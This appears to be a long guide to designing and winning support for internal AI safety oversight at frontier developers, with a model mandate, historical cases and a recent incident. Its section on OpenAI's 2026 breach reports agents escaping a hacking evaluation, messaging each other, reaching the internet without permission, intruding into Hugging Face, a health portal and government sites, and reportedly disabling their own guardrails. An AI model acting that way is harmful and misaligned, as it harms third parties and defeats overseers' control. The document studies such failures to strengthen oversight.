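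Most of these councils can only advise, and executives lead the two inside DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gained a governance section in April, but the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin and criticises the company for still relying on internal judgment. The Launch Review forum is therefore the body to examine most closely, especially for whether any member can delay a release over the product side's objections.

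### When the chief executive controls appointments

These powers may matter little if the chief executive picks the overseers. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found this problem in OpenAI's framework at the time. Company leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group, the framework did not protect members from removal, and the board relied on the group for its information. The chief executive therefore chose the people whose reports might lead the board to overrule a launch. Even a board that acts can lose. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned and most of them lost their seats.

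Caputo's remedy comes from American agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and interest from its own securities funds the agency. An AI company could have its board ratify appointments to the oversight function, protect members from dismissal, and set aside money that does not depend on growth. Caputo admits that this would slow the company down. These protections would also shield an overseer who was wrong, so fixed terms and a quick appeal are better than tenure.

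These protections make removing an overseer slower and more visible, but a board can amend the documents that contain them. If the chief executive can replace the board, the protections will not last. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whom Caputo discusses, argues that only a power rooted in the company's basic structure can last. Promises to an outside authority may be more durable. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a promise that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions.

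OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the best evidence against the sceptic. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's framework had committed it to pausing if a model reached the "Critical" threshold, and that it paused for the first time when it put Astra in that category for hacking. But the pause came weeks after a public disaster, when stopping also served the company's reputation, so it does not show that OpenAI would have followed the rule if its chief executive had wanted to continue.

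An internal safety function probably cannot stop a determined chief executive who has the support of investors and staff. The most it can do then is make sure that the board knows before the model is released and that the person who overruled it has signed the decision. Such cases are rare, though. Most of the failed reviews in the interview studies never reached a chief executive, because a product manager asked for a review too late or had never heard of the reviewers. An internal function can fix those problems. It can also change the mind of an undecided chief executive, as Anthropic's staff did when they won more tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

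### A model mandate

The mandate below is written for a company with a board committee and a small central team led by a safety officer. Its time periods and limits are starting points for negotiation.

1. The function checks whether the company's models, and the safeguards around them, meet the limits the company has set. It reviews each model before a training run above a size set by the board, before staff first use the model, before anyone outside does, and before any later widening of access or removal of a safeguard.

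2. Before training starts, the function and the development team agree in writing on the tests, the pass marks and the time each review will take. The function may add a test later if new evidence calls for it, and must explain why.

3. No model passes any point in clause 1 until the safety officer approves. The officer answers within ten working days of receiving the agreed material. If the officer misses that deadline, the chief executive decides under clause 6. Silence never counts as approval.

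4. The officer may halt training, internal use or release if a model appears to have crossed a limit or a safeguard has failed. The halt starts at once. The team may appeal to the chief executive, who decides within 48 hours, and the halt continues until then.

5. On everything else the function advises, and teams may disagree.

6. Only the chief executive may overrule the officer, in writing and with reasons. The officer adds a reply. The board committee receives both at least two working days before the activity goes ahead, and may extend the delay. At the highest level of risk, nothing goes ahead until the committee agrees.

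7. The function may read training records, test results, alerts, incident reports and the launch calendar, and may speak to any employee without permission. It tests models on the company's secure systems and keeps no copies of weights.

8. The officer reports to the chief executive on daily business and to the committee on findings, and meets the committee every quarter without other managers. The committee appoints the officer for four years and may dismiss them early only for misconduct or poor work, with reasons in its minutes.

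9. The committee sets the function's budget, staff numbers, computing allowance and pay each year. No bonus depends on revenue or a launch date. Managers may not cut these amounts during the year.

10. Any employee may bring a concern to the function, or to the committee if it involves the officer. The company will not punish anyone for an honest report.

11. Nobody may split, move or merge the function without the committee's consent. The chief executive must first name the person who will take over each duty.

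12. Once a year, an auditor who has never worked in the function examines a sample of its approvals and every override. The auditor compares them with what later went wrong and reports to the committee, which then renews or amends this mandate.

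## Winning support from engineering and product teams

Reviewers with a mandate can demand test results, but they can't make an engineer mention an odd result that was never recorded. For that, they need people who want to help. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews from February to July 2023 with 26 people in the United States who did AI ethics work at eight technology companies. They were asked how they had won that help. The researchers did not interview the product teams, so the evidence on what persuades those teams comes from the people who were trying to persuade them.

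### Allies and a sponsor

Allies mainly supply early information. Where product teams did not have to share their plans, ethics staff learned about launches from colleagues they had got to know, and one researcher relied on "folk knowledge" to decide what to audit. Some ethics staff ran workshops on famous technology failures, which led to joint projects. But the teams that agreed to cooperate were often those that already cared about fairness and had time to spare, and they may not have been building anything dangerous. Building these relationships also took engineers and researchers away from finding and fixing problems. An overseer with little time should start by listing the people who can block a review, since one ally on the team planning the next training run is more useful than several enthusiasts elsewhere.

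A sponsor is a senior person who uses their own authority to protect the function. *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993) offers a theory of how to win one. Senior managers can attend to only a few of the problems that people below them notice, so middle managers have to sell an issue, and they risk their credibility by doing so. Dutton and Ashford propose that sellers do better if they connect the issue to the organisation's performance, attach it to something managers already worry about, and bring other people with them. These propositions are not experimental results, but they suggest a sensible first meeting, where the overseer could bring the head of research a finding about the run that person is planning, together with an engineer from the same division who has checked it.

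According to Ahlawat and colleagues, committed leaders gave ethics teams money and staff, and backed them in arguments over what a release should include. This support lasted only while the leader stayed interested and the company's finances held up. One participant said such teams' work "can be wiped out overnight", and several participants lost their jobs in layoffs. A second sponsor in another division or a written mandate gives some protection.

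### Joining projects at the design stage

Early reviews cost less than late ones, but product teams do not always allow them. One applied scientist summed up the instructions for a major launch by saying that there were three months left and "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but these did not guarantee an early review.

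Reviewers who arrive late also start to ask for less. One participant, who found that product teams thought about responsible AI at the very end, concentrated on fixes that were still possible then instead of recommending better data. At another company, staff rushed out a list of blocked words before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how Microsoft gave each product team a security adviser, whom staff called the "security buddy". The team asked for an adviser while it was still planning the software. The adviser told the team what it would have to do before release, stayed until the software shipped, and warned managers if the security work was falling behind.

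An adviser who has helped a team for a year will find it hard to fail that team's product. At Microsoft, the advisers belonged to the same central group that carried out the final review. An AI developer could use advisers in the same way but give the final review to someone who has never advised the project. The adviser should join before researchers reserve chips for the run, because any later change means asking them to give some back.

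### Safety as product quality

When talking to product teams, many participants described harms as defects. They argued that false statements and abusive language would drive away customers. At social media companies, some looked for fixes that would also keep people on the platform. Some participants described harms this way to avoid arguments about values, while others believed that an ethical product was a better one.

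The argument that safety is part of product quality works for some dangers from frontier models. A coding model that cheats on its tests or deletes files is a bad product as well as a warning sign, so engineers have their own reasons to fix it. But a filter against biological weapons that refuses dangerous questions about viruses does nothing for ordinary customers and irritates the biologists it blocks by mistake. An overseer who has always justified safety as quality will have little to say in defence of a safeguard that makes the product worse.

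Ethics staff met this limit over much smaller matters. When an engineer wanted to promote local civic content, the product team was sceptical because such a "little sliver of content" would not help it meet its main targets. A product manager working on fairness said that if a fix significantly harmed the product and there was no near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way" to get it done.

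Legal risk was the most effective argument. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. But relying on the law narrows the work to what the law covers. One team that had worked on explaining AI systems to users was moved to compliance, and a member complained that the team now served the company instead of its users.

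### Tools that save engineers work

Several ethics teams built measurements of fairness or toxicity into the platforms where engineers already compared versions of a product, so the results appeared automatically beside the business figures. The teams usually built a measurement for one product and checked that it was useful before offering it to everyone. They also worked to make the results readable. A global company can compare hundreds of user groups, so one team summarised the results with a few figures, such as how widely they varied between groups.

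Engineers could still look at the figures and change nothing. As one participant said of a fairness measurement, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". The interviewees had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, probably because measuring a problem doesn't threaten anyone's launch date. Tools also miss problems. Microsoft's code scanners found many security errors, but the company still required people to review the code.

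At a frontier developer, a useful tool might automatically test each saved version of a model for dangerous capabilities during training. The research team would not have to set up the tests, and the overseer would get results months before release. The team and the overseer should agree beforehand which score triggers a full review, or the tool will only produce warnings that people ignore. Somebody also has to maintain the tool, and a small oversight function that spends its time supporting software will have little left for judging models.

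### Starting with a small pilot

A pilot lets reviewers make mistakes where little is at stake. Ethics staff tried new methods on less prominent products with easy problems. Some made release reviews optional at first, spent a while "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part, and later made the reviews compulsory with senior leaders' backing. By then the reviewers had learned what worked, and the product teams knew what to expect.

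Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, describe "tempered radicals", people who are committed to their organisation and also to a cause that conflicts with its culture. Safety overseers can be in the same position. Drawing on interviews, conversations and their own experience, Meyerson and Scully recommend small wins, which achieve something and show where the resistance lies without staking a person's whole career on one fight. They also warn that people who keep compromising and adopting insiders' language may gradually lose their original commitment.

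Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff across the occupation had stopped proposing broader programmes because they expected product teams to refuse, so managers hardly needed to reject any. The work that staff still did satisfied a regulator, improved the product for many users or responded to a public crisis. The researchers call this "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can launch.

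This danger is greater for frontier safety, where easy steps are a poor guide to hard ones. A research team may happily fill in forms and run automated tests for a year, but the overseer will have learned almost nothing about whether the company would stop a training run.

An oversight function with no track record would probably be refused if it asked for every necessary check at the start. The overseer can instead give the board committee a full list of those checks before the pilot begins, and report every quarter on which are still missing. The pilot should include at least one possible result that would inconvenience the team, such as a week's delay. The sponsor should also agree to a date on which the review becomes compulsory unless an executive explains in writing why it should not.

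### A mandate from the top: Microsoft's security programme

Microsoft had security specialists long before it had a security programme that its engineers could not avoid. A central team was already advising the Windows developers, and two employees published a book on writing secure code in December 2001, around the time an embarrassing flaw came to light. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) counted the effort that followed as the company's third security initiative in a year, and thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the company's leadership.

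In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, emailed every employee to say that they should choose fixing security problems over adding features when they couldn't do both. The next month Microsoft pulled more than 70 development teams off their projects for training, according to a timeline in eWeek. InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* reports that more than 8,500 engineers stopped their normal work to examine millions of lines of Windows code. Gates said the company had expected this to take 30 days. It took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million, or roughly $12,000 for each engineer. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, put the halt at 10 to 12 weeks for the server version, whose release Microsoft delayed.

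Lipner and Howard, who both worked on the programme, wrote that this "security push" would have been much harder without active support from top management. A central team could not have persuaded managers to release 8,500 people.

The company then had to make its emergency security work routine. In late 2002 and early 2003 it added a Final Security Review, which led to changes in the default settings of Windows Server 2003 before release. Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that senior leaders authorised a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, about two years after the memo. Each team worked out how attackers might strike while designing the software, then scanned and reviewed the code as it was written. Two to six months before the software was finished, people from outside the development group reviewed it. If they found a pattern of flaws, the developers were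 supposed to find out why the earlier steps had missed them.

The process became compulsory for software that handled personal data, served organisations or connected to a network. A stand-alone game for young children was exempt. Engineers had to take security training every year. Howard called the process "absolutely mandatory" and said the order came from Gates and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*.

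In 2004 Microsoft published early results, counted in security bulletins, the notices it issues when it fixes flaws.

| Product | What Microsoft compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server software | First 320 days of Windows 2000 and of Windows Server 2003 (critical or important bulletins only) | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
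| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

These are large falls, and the Windows comparison is the most convincing because both products were new. For SQL Server and Exchange, outsiders may have found the easiest flaws before the service pack came out. A later count in eWeek gave 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for its successor, a proportionally smaller fall. Lipner and Howard themselves said it was premature to make conclusive claims from such small samples.

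The benefits also came slowly, because the push did little for software that customers already had. By mid-September 2002 Microsoft had issued 48 security bulletins that year and, as Thurrott noted, was on course to beat the previous year's record of 60. An executive who judged the programme after nine months might have cancelled it. A sponsor of AI oversight needs to know in advance that closer inspection can make early figures look worse.

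Bill Gates' memo remained useful for years. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), a former Microsoft employee wrote that security staff elsewhere were still having arguments that Gates had settled at Microsoft. Microsoft staff could end such an argument by pointing to the memo.

But the process didn't keep up with the business. As it moved to online services, Microsoft (2014) acknowledged that security processes designed for boxed products released every three years were no longer sufficient. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key, a secret code that let them pass as legitimate users, to break into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

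The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board examined the attack in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had created the key used in the intrusion in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and had not finished automating the job. A software flaw then allowed the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, to open business ones. The State Department discovered the intrusion, not Microsoft. The board called it preventable, quoted Gates's memo and concluded that the company had drifted away from it. It also suggested that managers consider putting security work ahead of new features, as Gates had ordered in 2002.

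The 2002 programme concentrated on flaws in software before release, while much of what went wrong in 2023 concerned how Microsoft ran a service. The intrusion therefore does not show that the programme failed at its original job. A mandate that covers only an AI developer's public releases leaves the same kind of gap.

Microsoft's second attempt, the Secure Future Initiative, began in November 2023. Within about a year, the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on it, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*. That is four times as many people as in 2002, for far longer. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review, which gives people a personal reason to care after the chief executive's attention moves elsewhere. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that strong login protection covered 99.97% of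 the company's users and devices, and that the company had learned to check its defences continuously instead of auditing them periodically. These figures show that the work is getting done, but not yet that break-ins have become rarer.

### Collective pressure from staff

Employees who cannot persuade management individually can act together. Zald and Berger (1978), in *Social Movements in Organizations*, compared organisations to states and described three kinds of revolt. In a coup, a small group of insiders replaces the chief executive. In a bureaucratic insurgency, people in the middle of the organisation try to change a policy without removing its leaders, often outside the approved channels. A mass movement draws in large numbers of ordinary members and can range from a petition to a mutiny. Most quiet coalition-building by safety staff is closest to a bureaucratic insurgency. Since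 2026, AI employees have also tried large-scale petitions.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published the largest such statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list made that day had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

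The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's total, signed anonymously. If that many people withheld their names from a statement their bosses had signed, an overseer should expect few to put their names to a complaint about a particular launch.

The statement was easy for executives to support because, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it did not call on any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause. OpenAI said it supported developing such tools, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement may still help an overseer, because executives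 who have said publicly that the industry may need to slow down will find it harder to call a two-week delay unthinkable. Common rules would also weaken the argument that rivals do not wait.

Employees get a less favourable response when they ask their own company to give something up. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly 1,000 people at the two companies had urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Google nevertheless reached an agreement with the Pentagon, and hundreds of its staff condemned the deal in another letter, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). Google DeepMind's British staff then voted to unionise. They wanted an independent ethics oversight body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, Fortune (2026) reported, and their campaign included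 plans for "research strikes", in which they would stop working on products such as Gemini. The letters had not stopped the contract, but the union campaign led to talks. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined in May to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talk through a public mediation body.

Such campaigns carry the threat that skilled people might leave. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that researchers hold more power than their chief executives appear to. An experienced technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, and standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. The author concedes that one employee probably can't stop a release, that leaders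 control budgets, and that companies replace people who resign.

The power also belongs to particular people, who may not want more oversight. OpenAI's staff used theirs in 2023 to help bring back the chief executive whom the board had dismissed. A company may find it easier to lose safety researchers than the people who know how to train its next model. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this.

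The scarcity of engineers may not last either. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing most of the code added to its codebase, and a company that needs fewer engineers has less to lose when they leave. Staff who want a stronger oversight function therefore have reason to ask for it soon, and to make a specific request, such as a rule that no large training run starts without the safety officer's approval. The officer should leave the organising to them, because someone who has led a campaign against management will struggle to convince a research team that the next review is impartial.

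## Choosing the moment

In the months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that the executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release dates. By late August, OpenAI had made that kind of monitoring compulsory. The argument for it had changed little since the spring, but refusing now had worse consequences than agreeing.

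### Kingdon's three streams

A window is a limited period in which people can make a change that others had blocked. The best-known account comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who conducted 247 interviews in the late 1970s with people working on federal health and transport policy. He wanted to know why the government takes up some subjects and ignores others for decades. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three streams run through government largely independently of each other.

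Kingdon described three separate streams of problems, solutions and politics. Officials notice problems through a crisis, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing programme. Specialists work on solutions, often for years and often before anyone powerful has asked for one. Politics changes through elections, new personnel and shifts in public mood. A window opens when a problem or a political change makes leaders receptive, and a policy changes if somebody then connects all three streams. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They need a solution in hand, because leaders soon feel that they have dealt with the matter, or the people who cared move on.

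Inside an AI developer, the problem might be an incident or a bad test result. The solution might be a drafted mandate or a monitoring tool that already works, and the political will might come from an executive who is prepared to lose some weeks of training. OpenAI had two of the three in the spring of 2026. Its monitoring software already covered many of its frontier training runs, but not the tests that led to the breach.

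Kingdon studied the US government, and a chief executive can order changes much faster than Congress can pass them. Policy windows in companies are therefore probably easier to use, and the changes made during them easier to reverse. His model is also better at explaining past changes than at predicting new ones, so an overseer can use it to decide what to prepare but not to work out when a window will open.

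### Five openings

The durations below are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured them.

| Moment | What weakens resistance | How long it lasts | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding or sale of the company | No launch is at stake, and a buyer wants the deal | Until the parties sign | Clauses naming the overseers, their powers and who can change them |
| Before managers fix a launch calendar | Nobody has promised a date | A few weeks in each planning round | The length of each review and the computing power it needs |
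| After an incident | The harm is real, and stopping protects the company's reputation | Weeks, perhaps a few months | A short mandate, a tool that already runs somewhere, a record of earlier warnings |
| Change of leadership | The newcomer has no past decisions to defend | Roughly the first budget round | A list of existing commitments and of reviews that teams skipped |
| Ahead of a legal deadline | Lawyers and executives need a document by a fixed day | Until the company adopts the text | Wording that meets the law and adds the powers it leaves out |

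A sale gives founders more bargaining power than they are likely to have again, but they waste it if they settle for a vague promise, as DeepMind's founders did when Google promised an ethics board in 2014. They got a second chance to negotiate, which few founders do, when Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015.

The planning round is less dramatic but far more useful, because it recurs. Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger* summarises a Washington Post report that OpenAI's staff had a single week to test GPT-4o for safety before its May 2024 launch. One person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team denied that they had skimped, crediting dry runs done beforehand, but did not want to repeat the experience. An overseer who has done the dry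 runs can tell planners, before they set a launch date, how many days the real tests need.

A new leader can just as easily weaken oversight. The head of OpenAI's Preparedness team left the role in July 2024, and the replacement had left it by April 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that, around the time of the second departure, OpenAI put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders rotate every year, and spread the rest of the work across several teams. The first person to arrive with a plan, who may be the head of product, tends to get the reorganisation they want.

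Deadlines set by law, or by agreements such as the White House accord, are the easiest to foresee, and companies reliably produce documents to meet them. But OpenAI built its Frontier Governance Framework around legal obligations and left the practices that go beyond them in its older Preparedness Framework. Someone who wants a document to include more than the law requires has to get it added while the lawyers are still drafting.

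### OpenAI from July to November 2026

OpenAI's breach is a well-documented example of the incident window. It happened when agents, AI systems that pursue a task on their own for long periods, escaped from a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not grasp the significance of this. Staff repaired the affected service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had got out again.

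A security alert on 19 July finally exposed the activity, and OpenAI disclosed its part two days later. In its first statement, the company promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI then paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any task that could run code or reach the internet through tools, and assessed tasks one by one before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In August it also extended compulsory monitoring to every use of its Astra model with tools. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their workloads until the new requirements were met. Whether or not OpenAI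 intended it, this gave engineers who would normally resist the safeguards a reason to help finish them quickly, because they wanted their chips back. The same incentive could also tempt them to declare the safeguards finished too early.

Monitoring was the quickest part to expand because it already existed. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when OpenAI later replayed the July activity through the enlarged system, it raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face. The replay was a favourable test because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Containment was harder. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the rebuilt network and reached the internet. The alert came after about 15 minutes and a person began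 reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. That was about five times the 30 minutes OpenAI allowed.

By then the company was also searching its records back to January for other incidents. One was an intrusion into an Australian health portal on 18 June, which OpenAI identified on 11 August and reported to the Australian government on 10 September. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the known escapes belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, under testing procedures the company had since dropped. The September escape doesn't fit that account, because it happened under the new safeguards.

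On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, and within hours it halted training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This second pause lasted 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and during it the company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It is less clear when the first pause began. Condon places it in July, while OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*).

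Some of the best-known details come only from unnamed employees. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites one who said that a senior executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. The emails about monitoring are better supported because journalists read them. OpenAI says it takes every safety concern seriously. In October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, the company began automatically terminating agent workloads that lack a valid safety case.

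| Measure | Who says so | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models that use tools | OpenAI | In force on 18 November, and wider than in August: it covers all internal deployments with tools |
| No live internet access during frontier training | OpenAI | In force on 18 November |
| Safety review before each new stage | OpenAI | In force on 18 November |
| Termination of workloads without a safety case | OpenAI, via TechRadar | Announced in October; OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes in November |
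| Central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds | OpenAI, via ITHome | Described as working in November |
| Training pauses | OpenAI | Both ended, after two weeks and 11 days |
| 5% to 10% of computing resources moved away from training | Mark Chen, via Newsroom America | Stated in September |
| A quarter of production engineers moved to security | One unnamed person | Reported in November; no word on whether they have moved back |

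The measures that remained in November are mostly built into machines or attached to a step that every model must go through. The only information on whether they work comes from OpenAI.

### How attention fades

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, tested what companies do after a serious failure. They followed 146 drug companies from 1997 to 2004, and about 48 of them (33%) had a serious drug error in that time. They measured a company's focus on innovation by its patent applications, and its focus on safety by its drug testing and its publications about the results.

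After a serious error, patent applications fell significantly while testing and publication rose, as one of the researchers explains in Avnet's *Never Again…*. The error shifted the company's focus from new products towards safety, but the effect wore off. In Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?*, Polidoro explains that the press and public lose interest and the lack of further failures makes managers feel safe, until a new product or a round of cost-cutting seems more urgent. Staff turnover, reorganisation and new leaders speed up the forgetting, according to Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?*.

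The study suggests that a good safety record will itself weaken support for safety, so an overseer may not be able to keep a budget by succeeding. It can't be used to estimate how many weeks of support remain, because patents and trials are rough measures of what managers care about and drug companies work on a slower cycle than AI developers.

There are hints of the same pattern at OpenAI. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Nine weeks later OpenAI signed agreements that gave its embedded assessors considerably less, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he hopes the pilot will lead to more. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn had helped investigate the breach, according to KJZZ. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were connected to their safety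 concerns, and a couple of events in one autumn cannot establish a trend. There is also evidence against one, since OpenAI has kept its new controls and announced another "internal security sprint" in November, after Reuters asked it about years of employee warnings.

### Sixteen years at Sandia

The right moment can also take a very long time to come. Bob Peurifoy, an engineer, took charge of weapon development in 1973 at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Accident reports persuaded him that a fire or crash might set off some of the older bombs by sending stray electricity through damaged wiring. Sandia already had a remedy. A "strong link" in the firing circuit blocked all power until it received a unique signal, and a "weak link" was built to fail early in a fire and disable the weapon.

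In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, sent the government a letter urging it to refit or retire the unsafe weapons. The armed services preferred to spend their money on new ones, and some officers worried that extra safety devices might stop a bomb from working in war. New designs included the safety system from 1977, but much of the old stockpile went without it. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons burned for hours at an air base in North Dakota, and only the wind direction kept the flames away from them. Few people outside the weapons programme knew how serious the danger had been, so the fire put little pressure on anyone to act.

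The conditions for change came together in 1990. Newspapers had begun to report safety problems with US nuclear weapons, the Cold War was ending, and a House committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to examine the stockpile. In December the physicists backed the Sandia engineers and reported that only about half of the weapons had the modern electrical safety system.

Peurifoy's persistence succeeded because the solution was ready, he was still there to explain it, and outsiders had the standing to contradict the military. But the country was lucky for 16 years, and at today's pace an AI developer would release more than 50 major models in that time. If an AI developer refuses a safety overseer's proposal, the overseer should keep the design current and the warnings on file, and look for an outside body to present them to well before the next accident.

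### A rough design now or a better one later

Suppose a rough review would catch 40% of severe flaws and executives are 80% likely to accept it this month. Proposing it now gives a 32% chance of catching a given severe flaw. A better review that catches 70% but takes six months to prepare beats this only if executives are more than about 46% likely to accept it by then, even ignoring flaws that appear in the meantime. These numbers are invented, but if attention fades as it did in the drug companies, the chance of acceptance after six months will often be lower than that. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, a simulation study, also finds that the delay before an organisation responds strongly affects how well it learns in later cycles.

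One argument for waiting is that haste produces false confidence. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff quickly fixed the visible fault without understanding it and restarted the tests. A clumsy rule can also do lasting damage, since engineers who have lost a week to a pointless check will remember it when reviewers propose a useful one.

Most of this conflict disappears if the overseer separates its powers from its methods. Only executives or the board can grant the right to halt a run, access to unfinished models or a protected budget, and they may not be willing to do so again for years. Reviewers can improve tests, thresholds and forms themselves at any time. The overseer should therefore use the window to secure the powers, even if the first tests are crude. OpenAI took a similar approach to methods in its September proposals for reinforcement learning, which it said it expected to evolve, according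 to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Halting the dangerous activity first also gives time to design the rest, as long as somebody other than the team that wants to restart decides when the design is good enough. The rough version should set a date, perhaps six months away, on which the board must review it, and it should stay in force until the board replaces it. If it expired on that date instead, opponents would only have to wait.

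## Deciding what to keep confidential

An overseer who has drafted a mandate and is waiting for the right moment to propose it must decide who may see the draft. People who work on safety at AI companies also keep other things private, including the names of worried colleagues and, in one famous case, a plan to dismiss the chief executive. These kinds of secrecy need separate justifications, because a good reason for hiding a colleague's name does not justify hiding a decision.

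### Four kinds of secrecy

Keeping a draft proposal private is the easiest kind of confidentiality to defend, because an opponent who sees a half-finished proposal can use its mistakes to defeat it before the author has fixed them. But opponents also know things the drafter doesn't, such as how long a test actually delays a training run, so a proposal that stays private too long will be worse for it. The drafter should share it while the people affected can still change the text. Courts can also demand company documents, so the drafter should write nothing that would be embarrassing if a lawyer later read it aloud.

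Protecting people who raise concerns has a stronger moral case, because they could lose their jobs. An anonymous report hides the reporter's name from everybody, while a confidential one reveals it only to the recipient. Confidential reports are usually more useful, because the overseer can ask follow-up questions. But it is hard for the accused to answer a charge without knowing who made it. A fair compromise is to withhold the name but give the accused the substance of the complaint and a chance to reply before anyone reaches a finding. The overseer shouldn't promise more than that. A court can order disclosure, and if a model is about to hurt someone, the company may have to act at once, even if that makes the source easy to guess.

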